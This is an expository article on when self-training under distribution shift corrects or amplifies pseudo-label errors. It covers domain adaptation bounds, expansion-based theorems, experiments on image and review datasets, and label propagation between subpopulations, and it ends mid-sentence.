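# When self-training under distribution shift corrects errors and when it amplifies them

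## Self-training and the problem of learning from one's own predictions

Self-training is a machine learning method that adapts a classifier to new data by training it on its own predictions. Engineers use it when they have labels (correct answers) for data from one setting but only unlabeled data from the setting where the classifier must work. The difference between the settings is called a distribution shift, which is a change in the distribution of inputs or in the relation between inputs and labels. A classifier usually makes more mistakes after a shift, and self-training uses those mistakes as training labels, along with the correct predictions. The retrained classifier is sometimes more accurate than the original and sometimes less accurate.

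Email filtering is a standard example. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a filter that learned from the mail of a group of current users and must now work for a new user, who agrees with the others about what spam is but receives a different mix of mail. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A survey on domain adaptation theory*, describe a variant in which one person copies the settings of an office mailbox to a home computer. A filter that has processed only business mail may well class many private messages as spam, because their content, attachments and addresses differ. The labelled office mail is the source domain, and the unlabelled home mail is the target domain.

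### The loop and its relatives

The loop begins with ordinary supervised learning: the engineer trains a classifier on the office mail and its labels. This classifier, the teacher, then predicts a label for each message in the home mailbox, and these predictions become pseudo-labels. A new classifier, the student, trains on the home messages as if the pseudo-labels were correct. The student can then take the teacher's place, label the home mail afresh and supply the labels for another student, for as many rounds as the engineer likes. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, write one round, for a task with the two classes −1 and +1, as

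ST(θ, S) = the θ′ that minimizes (1/|S|) Σ ℓ( M_θ′(x), sign M_θ(x) )

Here S is the set of unlabeled examples x, θ and θ′ are the teacher's and student's parameters, M is the score a model computes for an input, and ℓ is a loss that penalizes differences between the student's output and the teacher's label. The formula contains no true target labels. Direct adaptation means running this loop on the target domain starting from the source model, with no intermediate domains.

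Many versions of self-training use only the classifier's more confident predictions. *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) describes a loop in which the classifier labels only the examples on which its confidence passes a threshold. These examples are added to the original labeled ones for training, and the loop repeats until no unlabeled examples remain or none passes the threshold. The threshold is based on the assumption that a classifier errs mostly near its decision boundary, where its prediction switches from one class to the other. A low threshold admits more wrong labels, while a very high one relies heavily on a confidence measure that may be biased. Distribution shift makes the second risk worse because the classifier's confidence was learned on different data.

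Pseudo-labels can be hard or soft. If the teacher gives a message an 80% probability of being spam, the hard label is "spam" and the soft label is the pair of probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2.

Entropy minimization needs no separate teacher. It makes a model's predictions on unlabeled data more confident by training the model to lower their entropy, −Σ p log p, which measures how undecided a prediction is. With base-2 logarithms, the entropy is 1 for an even split, about 0.72 for 0.8 and 0.2, and about 0.08 for 0.99 and 0.01. Lowering it moves the 80% message toward "spam", as would training on the hard label. In *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2022) therefore class entropy minimization as a form of self-training, equivalent in certain settings to pseudo-labeling with labels that change at every step.

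Consistency regularization acts on something else. It penalizes a model whose prediction changes when the input changes slightly, as when someone crops a photograph. In the version that Wei and colleagues use, the penalty is

R(G) = the average over x of [ 1 if some neighbor x′ of x has G(x′) ≠ G(x), otherwise 0 ]

where G(x) is the class that the model predicts. A filter that calls every message spam has a penalty of zero, so the penalty is of little use alone. Wei and colleagues combine it with pseudo-labels or, where they have none, with the requirement that the model assign enough examples to each class.

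Amini and colleagues place self-training, also called decision-directed learning, among the earliest approaches to learning from partly labeled data, and cite Scudder's 1965 paper. Wei and colleagues cite Yarowsky's 1995 work and regard the transductive support vector machine, which Vapnik proposed the same year, as another early version. In 1998 Blum and Mitchell introduced co-training, in which two classifiers label data for each other. For example, one might use the words on a web page and the other the links that point to it. Lee's 2013 workshop paper, *Pseudo-Label*, presented self-training as a simple and efficient method for deep neural networks, and by 2020 Kumar and colleagues could cite state-of-the-art results with self-training on ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark. Theory came later than practice, and the analyses that existed when Wei and colleagues began dealt mainly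 with linear models and often required data that were normally distributed or nearly so.

### Where a correction can come from

In self-training, a student that fits its hard pseudo-labels perfectly gives the same answers on those examples as its teacher, including the mistakes. A perfect fit, which would count as success in ordinary training, therefore brings no improvement. Amini and colleagues note that in the simplest case, where the classifier labels all the unlabeled data at once, the next classifier performs the same as the initial one. Kumar and colleagues prove related results for models without regularization and for soft labels. Yet Wei and colleagues observe that students often outperform their teachers without access to any true target labels, so the improvement must come from something other than the pseudo-labels.

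A little bookkeeping shows what has to happen. With two classes, whenever student and teacher disagree, exactly one of them is right. Hence

student's error = teacher's error − (share of examples where they disagree and the teacher is wrong) + (share where they disagree and the teacher is right)

Suppose the teacher mislabels 200 of 1,000 home messages and the student disagrees with it on 120. If 90 of those disagreements fall on the teacher's mistakes and 30 on its correct labels, the student makes 140 errors. If 30 fall on mistakes and 90 on correct labels, it makes 260. (With more than two classes, the student can also replace one wrong label with another, which leaves the number of errors unchanged.) So to improve on its teacher, a student must disagree with it mostly where the teacher is wrong, but the training data doesn't mark which labels are wrong.

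Structure in the data can influence where the student disagrees with the teacher. If a mislabeled message closely resembles several that the teacher labeled correctly, a penalty for treating similar messages differently will tend to correct the error. Wei and colleagues formalize this with a property called expansion, which guarantees that wrong labels have enough correctly labeled neighbors. Limits on the model can have a similar effect, because a student that can draw only a simple boundary cannot reproduce irregularly scattered errors and smooths them out. But when the teacher's errors follow a regular pattern and the correct labels are the irregular exceptions, the same limit leads the student to keep the errors and smooth out the correct labels.

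The result also depends heavily on the model's starting features. If pretraining on large unlabeled collections has already placed home messages near office messages of the same class, the labels carry over with few mistakes from the start. The order in which the data arrive matters too, because a shift too large for one round of self-training may be manageable as a series of small ones. None of these influences is guaranteed to help, since the neighbors of an example may share its wrong label and the starting features may tie a class to something irrelevant.

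### What the older theories cover

Theories of adaptation, which predate most of the analysis of self-training, give little help in predicting when it will correct errors and when it will amplify them if source and target do not overlap. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives a simple example. Each input is a point in a square, with two features that run from −1 to 1, and the true label is 1 when feature 2 is positive and 0 otherwise. Source examples fill the upper-left and lower-right quarters of the square, and target examples fill the other two. The rules "feature 2 is above 0" and "feature 1 is below 0" both classify the source data perfectly. On the target data, the rule on feature 2 is always right and the rule on feature 1 is always wrong, but nothing in the labeled source data or the unlabeled target data favors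 either rule. A teacher that has learned the rule on feature 1 will label every target example incorrectly, and a student can fit those labels with no training error because they follow a regular pattern.

Importance weighting, the classical remedy for distribution shift, trains on the source examples but gives more weight to those that are more common in the target domain than in the source. The weight of an input is the ratio of its two densities, w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x), and the learner minimizes the weighted loss (1/n) Σ w(x) ℓ(h(x), y) over the n labeled source examples. This average converges to the target loss if the relation between inputs and labels is the same in both domains (covariate shift) and the source density stays above some positive number wherever the target has examples. The square meets the first condition but not the second, because every source example gets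 a weight of zero and the ratio is undefined for the target examples.

This failure is usual for images and text. *Outcome Assumptions and Duality Theory for Balancing Weights* (2022) notes that requiring the density ratio to exist can be highly restrictive in high dimensions. Kumar and colleagues add that even where domains overlap, the ratio often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If the densities differ by a factor of two on each of 100 independent features, the ratio can reach 2 to the power 100, or about 10^30, and a handful of examples will dominate the average. A thin overlap is therefore of little practical use. *ODD* (2025), a paper on estimating a model's performance under shift, counts an input as part of the overlap only if its density exceeds a threshold α in both domains.

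Ben-David and colleagues avoid density ratios and ask instead how well a classifier can tell the two domains apart. One labels every source input 0 and every target input 1, ignores the real labels, and trains a classifier to separate the groups. If it does no better than chance the divergence d between the domains is 0, and if it separates them perfectly d is 2. Their theorem then holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every classifier h in a chosen class H:

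target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + 4√( (2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m ) + λ

In this formula, m is the number of unlabeled examples from each domain, v is the VC dimension of H (a measure of how rich the class is), and λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H achieves. The classifier that separates the domains comes from a somewhat larger class, whose members are the sets on which two classifiers in H disagree.

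The bound is informative when the two domains look much alike. If the domain classifier has an error rate of 10%, ½d is already 0.8. With perfect separation it is 1, and the bound rules out no target error. This happens in the square, where the two rules agree on every source example and disagree on every target example, so d takes its largest value even though a perfect classifier for both domains exists (λ = 0). The theorem also concerns the source-trained classifier as it stands, and leaves open what a round of self-training would do to it. Kumar and colleagues describe this line of theory as giving conditions under which a source model does well on the target without any adaptation.

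### What no method can do

A better algorithm would not close the gap. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) studied three conditions that might make adaptation possible: covariate shift, a small divergence between the domains, and the existence of one classifier with low error on both. By the bound above, a small divergence and a good joint classifier together suffice. Covariate shift cannot replace either of them. As Redko and colleagues state the theorems, if covariate shift holds with only one of the other two conditions, there are source and target distributions on which every algorithm, for some labeling of the target, has an error of at least one half with probability at least one half, however large the samples. The square shows how this can happen when a good joint classifier exists but the domains lie far apart. For the opposite case,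 Redko and colleagues place source and target examples at alternating points of a fine grid on a line, and label every source point 0 and every target point 1. Classifiers that only set a threshold on the line can hardly separate the domains, and the best source classifier is wrong on nearly the whole target.

Ben David and colleagues also prove that reweighting can greatly improve the result on one task and badly damage it on another, even when the two tasks have identical training data. The survey by Redko and colleagues gives an example. Suppose the source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere, and all target inputs lie above 0.9. The classifier can only choose a threshold and predict 1 below it. Its best threshold on the source is 0.7, which has an error of 10% there. If the target labels are 1, this rule is wrong on every target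 example, and reweighting corrects all of these errors because it counts only the source examples above 0.9, which also have label 1. If the target labels are 0, the original rule is perfect and reweighting makes every target prediction wrong. (The survey prints label 1 for the second task as well, but its error figures fit only label 0.) An engineer who has only labeled source data and unlabeled target data cannot tell which of the two tasks they face, however much data they collect.

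Domain adaptation can require an infeasible number of examples even under generous assumptions. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* (2012), Ben-David and Urner considered a target domain in which all examples have the same label, so that one labeled target example would be enough to learn it, and a source domain in which every input is at least half as likely as it is in the target. For error ε and failure probability δ, an algorithm still needs at least √( (1 − 2(ε + δ)) |X| ) examples in total, where |X| is the number of possible inputs. This is because source inputs outside the target domain may have the opposite label. If similar inputs need not have similar labels, an algorithm can learn which label applies only from an input that appears in both samples. For black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, with ε and δ at 0.1, the formula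 gives about 10^118 examples. Even if labels are assumed to change only gradually from one input to the next, the number of examples required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Ben-David and Urner also proved that unlabeled target data have value, because in certain settings they can make up most of the necessary examples.

Any guarantee for self-training therefore depends on an assumption about how source and target relate. Comparing these guarantees requires a common measure, which here is target error, the share of target examples that a model misclassifies. Self-training corrects errors when the final student has a lower target error than the starting model, and amplifies them when it has a higher one. The starting model is the one before any self-training, so a run that improves for three rounds and then drops below its original accuracy counts as amplification. Researchers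 need true target labels held out from training to tell which has happened, because training loss measures agreement with the pseudo-labels, and a student can match those perfectly even when they are all wrong.

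## Correcting wrong pseudo-labels through neighboring examples

Wei and colleagues proved that a student disagrees with its teacher mostly where the teacher is wrong if the target data meet two conditions. Examples of the same class must lie close enough together for correct labels to outweigh nearby wrong ones, and examples of different classes must lie far enough apart that few have neighbors from another class. The source domain affects this result only through the teacher, so the size of the shift matters only through how many target examples the teacher mislabels and where they lie.

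### Neighborhoods, expansion and separation

The definitions start from small changes to an input. For an input x, let B(x) contain every point within a distance r of some augmented version of x, such as a cropped photograph. Without augmentation, B(x) is a ball of radius r around x. Two examples are neighbors if these sets overlap:

N(x) = { x′ : B(x) and B(x′) have a point in common }

The neighborhood N(V) of a group V contains V's members and all their neighbors. The consistency penalty R(G) compares the label G gives x with the labels it gives the points in B(x). If G is consistent at two neighboring examples x and x', it gives them the same label, because both labels must match the label of the point that B(x) and B(x') share.

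Expansion is a condition on the size of neighborhoods. A distribution satisfies (a, c)-expansion if, in every class i, every group V that makes up at most a share a of the class has

P_i(N(V)) ≥ min{ c · P_i(V), 1 }

where P_i(V) is V's share of class i. With a = 0.1 and c = 6, for example, any 2% of a class must have a neighborhood that covers at least 12% of it. Separation limits the contact between classes. If G* is the true labeling, μ is an upper limit on R(G*), so at most a share μ of the examples have a point of another class in B(x).

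Wei and colleagues show that a mixture of normal distributions can meet both conditions. Suppose each class is a normal distribution in d dimensions with variance 1/d in every direction, r is 1/(2√d), and there is no augmentation. Two examples are then neighbors if they lie within one standard deviation, 1/√d, of each other. Among all groups with a given share p of the class, a half-space has the smallest neighborhood. Moving its boundary outward by one standard deviation raises its share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + 1), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For p = 0.5, the new share is 0.84, which is 1.68 times the original. Smaller groups grow by larger factors, so the mixture satisfies (0.5, 1.5)-expansion. If the class means lie at least about √(log d)/√d apart, μ is also very small in high dimensions. The same expansion holds for classes that lie on curved surfaces if r grows with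 the distortion.

Both properties depend on what counts as a neighbor. A larger r or stronger augmentation enlarges the neighborhoods and so raises c, but it also brings more examples within reach of another class, which raises μ.

### The theorem and its break-even point

The student in the theorem minimizes a weighted sum of two quantities: the penalty R(G) and the share D(G) of target examples on which it disagrees with the teacher. If e is the teacher's target error, the objective is

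L(G) = (c + 1)/(c − 1) · D(G) + 2c/(c − 1) · R(G) − e

The last term is a constant and has no influence on which student is best. With it, however, L(G) is an upper bound on the error of G, and this holds for every classifier. The theorem follows in one step. The true labeling disagrees with the teacher exactly on the teacher's mistakes, so D(G*) = e, and its penalty is at most μ. The minimizer scores no worse than the true labeling, and therefore

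student's error ≤ 2/(c − 1) · e + 2c/(c − 1) · μ

The theorem assumes that ā, the largest share of any class that the teacher mislabels, is below 1/3. It also assumes that every group up to size ā expands by a factor above 3. The c in the formulas is the smaller of this factor and 1/ā.

Suppose the teacher mislabels 10% of the target examples, c is 6 and μ is 0.5%. The bound is then 2/5 of 10% plus 12/5 of 0.5%, which comes to 5.2%, about half the teacher's error. (For c to be 6, the teacher may mislabel at most a sixth of any class.) The bound is lower than the teacher's error only if

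μ < (c − 3)/(2c) · e

With c = 6, the theorem guarantees an improvement if μ is below a quarter of the teacher's error, here 2.5%. With c = 4, the limit is an eighth, or 1.25%, and with c = 3 it is zero. Above the limit, the student may still improve, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

The normal mixture, with an expansion factor of 1.5, does not meet these conditions. Wei and colleagues note that tripling the radius gives (0.16, 6)-expansion, which meets them. A more accurate teacher also helps, because smaller groups expand by a larger factor. If the teacher mislabels at most 10% of each class, the formula above gives a factor of 3.9 at the original radius.

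Good data can lower the bound only so far, because c is at most 1/ā. When the teacher's errors are spread evenly over the classes and μ is zero, the best possible bound is 2e²/(1 − e). This is 2.2% for a teacher with 10% error but 25.7% for a teacher with 30% error, so the guarantee is weakest for the least accurate teachers.

The factor must exceed 3 because the method relies on pseudo-labels, which can be wrong in the way that most harms the student. In a companion theorem without pseudo-labels, Wei and colleagues need only c > 1, though the condition must hold for all groups up to half a class. The classifier minimizes inconsistency while assigning enough examples to each class, and its error is at most μ times the larger of c/(c − 1) and 2. This bound doesn't depend on the teacher's error. But the classifier only sorts the examples into groups, so someone still has to determine which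 class each group represents.

If the student becomes the next teacher and still meets the conditions, a second round lowers the bound in the example from 5.2% to 3.3%, and a third lowers it to 2.5%. With further rounds, the bound approaches 2cμ/(c − 3), or 2%. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) gives a reason for caution about long runs. In its model, a linear regression with more parameters than examples, repeated rounds remove noise from the labels but also gradually lose the signal. The theorem excludes this loss of signal by assuming that every student is an exact minimizer over the whole population and can represent the true labeling. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* conjectures that deep networks show the same trade-off and tests this over four rounds on a standard set of small photographs with deliberately corrupted labels.

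### Why wrong labels are costly to keep

The proof works by counting disagreements between the student and the teacher. Suppose c is 6 and the target population is divided into 1,000 equal parts, of which the teacher mislabels 100. The student is consistent everywhere and is allowed to disagree with the teacher on up to 100 parts, because the true labeling would disagree with the teacher on that many.

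Suppose the student is also wrong on 30 of the 100 parts that the teacher mislabels. The neighborhood of these 30 within their own classes contains at least 180 parts. The teacher mislabels at most 100 of those, so it is right on at least 80. The student has to label those like their neighbors, and therefore wrongly, so it disagrees with the teacher on them. It also disagrees on the 70 mistakes it has corrected, which makes at least 150 disagreements, 50 over the limit. If the student is wrong on only 20 of the teacher's mistakes, the same calculation gives at least 20 + 80 = 100 disagreements, exactly the limit. The 80 corrections then allow at most 20 new mistakes, so the student's error is at most 4%. In general, the remaining mistakes and the new ones each amount to at most e/(c − 1), and together they give the first term of the bound.

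Without the consistency penalty, copying the teacher would be the best solution because it makes D(G) zero. Expansion makes the penalty for copying large. Since L(G) is at least the error of G, a copy of the teacher must have R(G) ≥ (c − 1)/c · e. With 10% error and c = 6, the teacher is inconsistent on at least 8.3% of the target examples. Copying it gives an objective of at least 10%, while the true labeling gives at most 5.2%.

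### Clusters without correct neighbors

The count no longer favors correction when a group of wrong labels has no correctly labeled neighbors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 home messages come from a football club and resemble no other mail, and the office spam filter marks all 50 as spam. The neighborhood of this group is the group itself, so its expansion factor is 1. A student that copies the teacher's labels for these messages has no disagreements and no inconsistencies, while one that corrects them has 50 disagreements. Minimizing the objective therefore preserves all 50 errors, in this round and in later ones.

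A consistent student can make more errors than its teacher on a cluster that the teacher has only partly mislabeled. Take an isolated cluster of 100 legitimate messages, connected among themselves, of which the teacher marks 60 as spam. A consistent student has to give all 100 the same label. Choosing "spam" disagrees with the teacher on 40 messages and choosing "not spam" disagrees on 60, so the student chooses "spam" and the errors rise from 60 to 100. If the teacher had mislabeled only 40, the student would have chosen "not spam" and removed all 40 errors. The student thus takes a majority vote of the teacher's labels within each connected cluster. The expansion condition excludes the harmful case, because the 60 mislabeled messages have a neighborhood of at most 100, a factor of only 1.7. A low overall teacher error does not exclude it, since that error is just 6% if the other 900 messages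 have correct labels.

Distribution shift can easily produce such clusters. A teacher may mislabel an entire type of example that was missing from the source domain, or examples where a spurious feature misleads it. In the square example of Johansson and colleagues, the teacher that learned the wrong rule mislabels the whole target domain. No degree of expansion helps, because the teacher is wrong on far more than a third of each class.

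### The co-training version

Expansion entered the theory of self-training through co-training, where each of the two classifiers has its own set of features, or view, of the examples. Balcan, Blum and Yang (2005), in *Co-Training and Expansion*, assume that each classifier is confident about some positive examples and has no opinion on the rest. The positive examples are ε-expanding if, whatever the two sets of confident predictions are,

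Pr(exactly one classifier is confident) ≥ ε · min{ Pr(both are), Pr(neither is) }

Co-training makes progress through examples that only one classifier is confident about, because that classifier can label them for the other. If there are always enough of these, co-training reaches a final error of ε_fin in a number of rounds on the order of (1/ε) log(1/ε_fin) + 1/(ερ), where ρ is the share of examples that the classifiers cover at the start. Earlier analyses had assumed that the two views are independent given the label, which is strong enough that a single round suffices. Expansion allows sparser links between the views. In one example from Balcan and colleagues, each cluster in one view is linked to only three in the other, so labels spread step by step. *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (2017) weakens the condition further, requiring only that the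 two confident sets differ, with no minimum ε.

The theorem of Balcan and colleagues assumes that the classifiers are never "confident but wrong", which rules out the errors that self-training has to correct. They also give a heuristic analysis without this assumption, in which the two views contradict each other on a share η of the examples. Expansion then spreads wrong labels along the same links as correct ones. At first the coverage of the positive examples grows exponentially, while the share of confident labels that are correct falls only linearly. Once the classifiers have covered nearly all the positive examples, only wrong labels can keep spreading, and their share rises quickly. In simulations with η at 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, accuracy on the negative examples fell over successive rounds.

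Wei and colleagues describe their assumption as conceptually equivalent to co-training's if an example and its neighbor are treated as the two views. They add an objective under which correctly labeled neighbors can override wrong pseudo-labels, whereas co-training passes on every confident label unchanged.

### Whether images expand

Expansion is hard to verify because it concerns every example that could occur, and a dataset contains only a few. Wei and colleagues therefore used BigGAN, a neural network that generates realistic images, as a population they could search. They trained a classifier on 1,000 generated images from each of ten broad classes, such as dog, insect and truck, and it mislabeled 6.26% of the validation images. Then they took 200 images per class and searched near each one for an image the classifier mislabels, by adjusting the generator's input. They found one for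 20% of the images within a distance of 19.8, which they describe as an average change of 0.024 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The neighborhood of the mislabeled images is therefore about 20% of the population, 3.2 times the 6.26% that is mislabeled.

The expansion factor of 3.2 is barely above the required 3. At this factor, the bound is 5.7% even if μ is zero, and the theorem no longer guarantees improvement once μ exceeds about 0.2%. Wei and colleagues did not measure μ at this distance, though they judged by eye that the neighbors were very similar. They measured the neighborhood of the mislabeled set as a whole, but the theorem also requires smaller groups within that set to expand, and a set with a large neighborhood can still contain an isolated cluster.

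The evidence for the mechanism is better. After self-training on 10,000 unlabeled images per class with a consistency penalty, the student's error was 4.31%, lower than the bound could have guaranteed. Excluding images almost identical to their starting image, the student correctly classified 67% of the mislabeled images from the search. It corrected a larger share of the images close to their starting image than of those further away, as expected if correctly labeled neighbors cause the corrections.

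The training sample itself does not expand. In the normal mixture, two examples of the same class typically lie about √2 apart, while neighbors must lie within 1/√d, which is 0.01 when d is 10,000, so almost no two training examples are neighbors. With the generated images, too, the nearest images in a training set of 100,000 were much further away than those the search found. A method that passes labels directly between training examples, such as nearest-neighbor classification, would need a sample that grows exponentially with the dimension.

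A network can avoid this requirement because it learns a function that also applies between the training examples. Training makes it consistent around each example separately, and this consistency carries over to unseen examples if the network is stable enough. Wei and colleagues express this as a bound that holds with high probability:

R(G) ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most t) + Õ( Σ √q ‖W_i‖ / (t√n) ) + a small term

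Here n is the number of unlabeled examples, the W_i are the network's weight matrices, q is the width of its widest layer, and Õ hides logarithmic factors. The margin is the smallest disturbance to the network's layers, at any point of B(x), that changes the prediction. If a network can separate the classes with a large margin, the number of examples needed grows only polynomially with the dimension.

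### From the ideal minimizer to a training run

The theorem describes the best possible student, which training a deep network may not find. But L(G) bounds the error of every classifier, including one from a run that stopped early, so a student far from the minimum can still be guaranteed to beat its teacher. Suppose again that the teacher has 10% error and c = 6. A student that disagrees with it on 11% of the examples and is inconsistent on 1.5% has an error of at most 1.4 × 11% + 2.4 × 1.5% − 10% = 9%. A small increase in inconsistency removes this guarantee, since at 2% the bound rises to 10.2%, above the teacher's error.

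Engineers can't calculate L(G), because it contains the teacher's error and the expansion factor, which they don't know without target labels. R(G) depends on the worst point in each B(x), which they can only search for. Wei and colleagues use virtual adversarial training (VAT) in their experiments, which takes one gradient step toward a point where the prediction changes and penalizes the change there. They tested the parts of their objective on six shifts between image datasets, and the table gives the target error in percent. The full method adds a term that enlarges the margin, and it replaces the pseudo-labels that the student fits worst with entropy minimization. The last column is for training without pseudo-labels, which combines entropy minimization, VAT and the margin term with training on the labeled source data.

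| Source → target | Source model | Pseudo-labels only | Pseudo-labels + VAT | Full method | No pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → SVHN (handwritten digits to house numbers) | 64.2 | 61.7 | 58.3 | 53.2 | 79.4 |
| MNIST → MNIST-M (plain to colored backgrounds) | 42.7 | 39.3 | 20.2 | 6.2 | 71.1 |
| SVHN → MNIST | 14.6 | 7.7 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 16.8 |
| SynDigits → SVHN (synthetic digits to house numbers) | 13.7 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 16.4 |
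| SynSigns → GTSRB (synthetic to real traffic signs) | 22.2 | 14.3 | 9.5 | 4.6 | 57.2 |
| STL-10 → CIFAR-10 (object photographs) | 41.3 | 38.0 | 37.7 | 33.0 | 32.4 |

Adding VAT to pseudo-labels lowered the error on all six shifts, as the theory suggests, but by only 0.3 points on STL-10 → CIFAR-10. The theorem does not cover three of the source models, whose errors above 40% mean that they mislabel more than a third of at least one class. Self-training still improved all three, cutting one model's error from 42.7% to 6.2%, so the theorem's conditions are evidently sufficient but not necessary. Pseudo-labels alone also helped every time, which the theory does not explain, because without a penalty the best solution is to copy the teacher. The limits of the network or its training must have kept the students from copying exactly. Without pseudo-labels, self-training amplified the errors on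 five of the six shifts.

These figures are probably better than an engineer without target labels could expect. Wei and colleagues chose the learning rate and the penalty weight using labeled target data. They also report the best accuracy each run reached at any point, so a run that improved and later deteriorated would still count as a success. Each figure, except those for the full method, comes from a single run.

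The theorem treats pseudo-labels as hard, but later work suggests that the choice of label matters. *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model* (2025) analyzes linear models that learn from noisy labels and then retrain on their own soft labels. The soft labels that most helped the retrained model were more extreme than the original model's predicted probabilities. The paper's formulas hold for very large samples and dimensions, so they may be less accurate for the deep networks in the table.

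### Teachers that label only some examples

Many teachers are much weaker than their students and give no label to some inputs. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, consider a teacher that labels a film review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurs more often, and otherwise abstains. A good student has to correct the teacher's wrong labels and also label the reviews that the teacher left unlabeled. *Co-training Improves Prompt-based Learning for Large Language Models* (2022) had already reported both effects in co-training and named them pseudolabel correction and coverage expansion.

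The theorem of Wei and colleagues does not fit this setting well. Lang and colleagues show that a direct adaptation would require the teacher to label at least two thirds of all inputs. They therefore define expansion between two sets A and B. Every group U that makes up more than a share q of B must have neighbors in A, and these must make up more than c times that share of A. Because c now compares shares of two different sets, values below 1 can be enough. To correct labels in a given class, let B be the covered examples with correct pseudo-labels and A those with wrong ones. If α is the teacher's error on the covered examples of the class, D the student's disagreement with the teacher there, and ν the share on which the student is inconsistent, then a student that fits the pseudo-labels reasonably well has

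student's error ≤ D + α(1 − 3c/2) + 2α/(1 − 2α) · ν

Without an expansion assumption, the bound would be D + α. A fully consistent student is certain to improve on its teacher if D is less than 1.5cα.

Extending labels to uncovered examples, for which the student never saw a label, requires those examples to have neighbors among both the correctly and the incorrectly labeled ones. Requiring incorrectly labeled neighbors tightens the bound because the mix of labels around the uncovered examples then resembles the mix in the covered set. For a fully consistent student, the error on uncovered examples is at most (D − cα)/(c(1 − 2α)), or q if that is larger. If c is 1, the teacher's error α is 10% and the student disagrees with the teacher on a fraction D = 14% of the covered examples, the formula gives 5%.

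Lang and colleagues also relax the consistency requirement. The penalty R(G) counts an example as inconsistent if even one point in B(x) gets a different label, and ordinary networks rarely label every such point the same way. In the relaxed version, a student only has to give most examples the same label as most of their neighbors. For example, if a random neighbor gets a different label 1% of the time on average, at least 90% of the examples agree with at least 90% of their neighbors. This version requires the data to satisfy a stronger form of expansion, in which neighborhoods stay large even after one removes a small share of the links between examples.

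Assumptions about labels within a neighborhood can also rule out correction through neighbors. *DC-W2S* (2026), a method for training models that score the steps of biological reasoning, includes a generalization bound for students whose scores vary smoothly between similar steps. The bound assumes that all steps in a neighborhood have the same weak label. Under that assumption, a wrong label never has a correctly labeled neighbor, so any correction has to come from another source. The bound therefore concerns how well results on the training sample carry over to new steps.

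Unlike the original condition, the version of Lang and colleagues is one that researchers can estimate from a finite sample. Checking every possible group is computationally intractable, but their theorems need expansion only for groups that some student in the chosen model class could produce through its mistakes or correct predictions. Since a sample rarely contains neighboring pairs, they generate a neighbor for each example. For a group U, the estimated factor is

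ĉ(U) = (share of the sample from A whose generated neighbor falls in U) / (share of the sample from B that lies in U)

With high probability, ĉ(U) exceeds the true factor by at most on the order of √(v/n), where v measures the complexity of the family of groups and n is the size of the sample from A. Finding the worst group is still intractable. The paper's estimate is therefore the lowest ĉ among the groups produced by many students, each trained on a different sample. This can overstate expansion, because a worse group may exist that no student produced.

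The test was run on IMDb film reviews, with linear classifiers on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that turns text into vectors. A language model generated uncovered neighbors by paraphrasing reviews without the words "horrible" and "incredible", and GPT-4 generated correctly labeled ones by working the right word into a paraphrase. Among the covered negative reviews, the teacher's error was 11%, D was 12% and the measured c was 0.85. D is below the limit 1.5cα, which is 14% here, so the theory predicts correction, and the student's error was 4%. Among the covered positive reviews, the teacher's error was 33%, D was 29% and c was 0.50. D is now above the limit of 25%, so the theory does not guarantee correction, and the student's error rose slightly to 35%. The same student thus corrected errors in one class and amplified them in the other, and the measured expansion distinguished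 the two cases. On uncovered reviews, its errors were 16% for negative and 29% for positive ones, below the bounds of 37% and 33%.

The student's features make a large difference here. Lang and colleagues point out that a student that only counts words could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible". It would then reproduce the teacher's labels perfectly and learn nothing about reviews that contain neither word.

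The experiment covers one dataset and one very simple teacher, so it is weak evidence that measured expansion predicts correction in general. The test also requires the true labels of the sampled reviews to determine which pseudo-labels are wrong. A researcher can use it to explain why self-training succeeded or failed on a benchmark, but an engineer with only unlabeled target data cannot use it to decide whether to self-train.

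## Passing labels from source subpopulations to target subpopulations

Self-training preserves a cluster of wrong pseudo-labels if no correctly labeled example lies near it, as with the football club's messages that the office filter marked as spam. Labeled source data can supply such examples. If the office has a sports club whose announcements resemble the football club's, a student that labels similar messages alike will extend the office label to the home messages, whatever the teacher predicted for them. Cai, Gao and colleagues (2021) prove a bound on the resulting target error in *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift*. The bound holds even if the teacher is wrong on every target example, provided that it is informative about the source.

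### Pairs of subpopulations

In the theorem, the source domain is divided into subpopulations S_1, …, S_m and the target domain into T_1, …, T_m, with each S_i paired with T_i. Both members of a pair belong to the same class, and different pairs do not overlap. A class can contain many pairs. In an example from Cai and colleagues, poodles eating dog food are a source subpopulation in the dog class, and Labradors eating meat are the paired target subpopulation.

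On every source subpopulation, the teacher must predict the true class more often than any other class k, by a margin γ:

P(teacher predicts the true class on S_i) ≥ P(teacher predicts k on S_i) + γ

With two classes, γ = 0.6 means that the teacher is right on at least 80% of every source subpopulation. A second number, r, is the largest factor by which a subpopulation's share grows from source to target. Suppose half the source vehicles are cars and half motorcycles, while 10% of the target vehicles are cars and 90% motorcycles. If vehicles are equally common in both domains, r is 1.8.

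The expansion condition applies within each pair of subpopulations, where the source S_i and the target T_i carry equal weight. Any subset that makes up at most half of a pair must have a neighborhood within that pair that is at least c times the subset's size, for some c > 1, or that covers the whole pair. Because T_i is exactly half of its pair, it must have neighbors in S_i. Different pairs need not be connected, so a class can consist of many separate pairs.

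The student is the classifier G that solves

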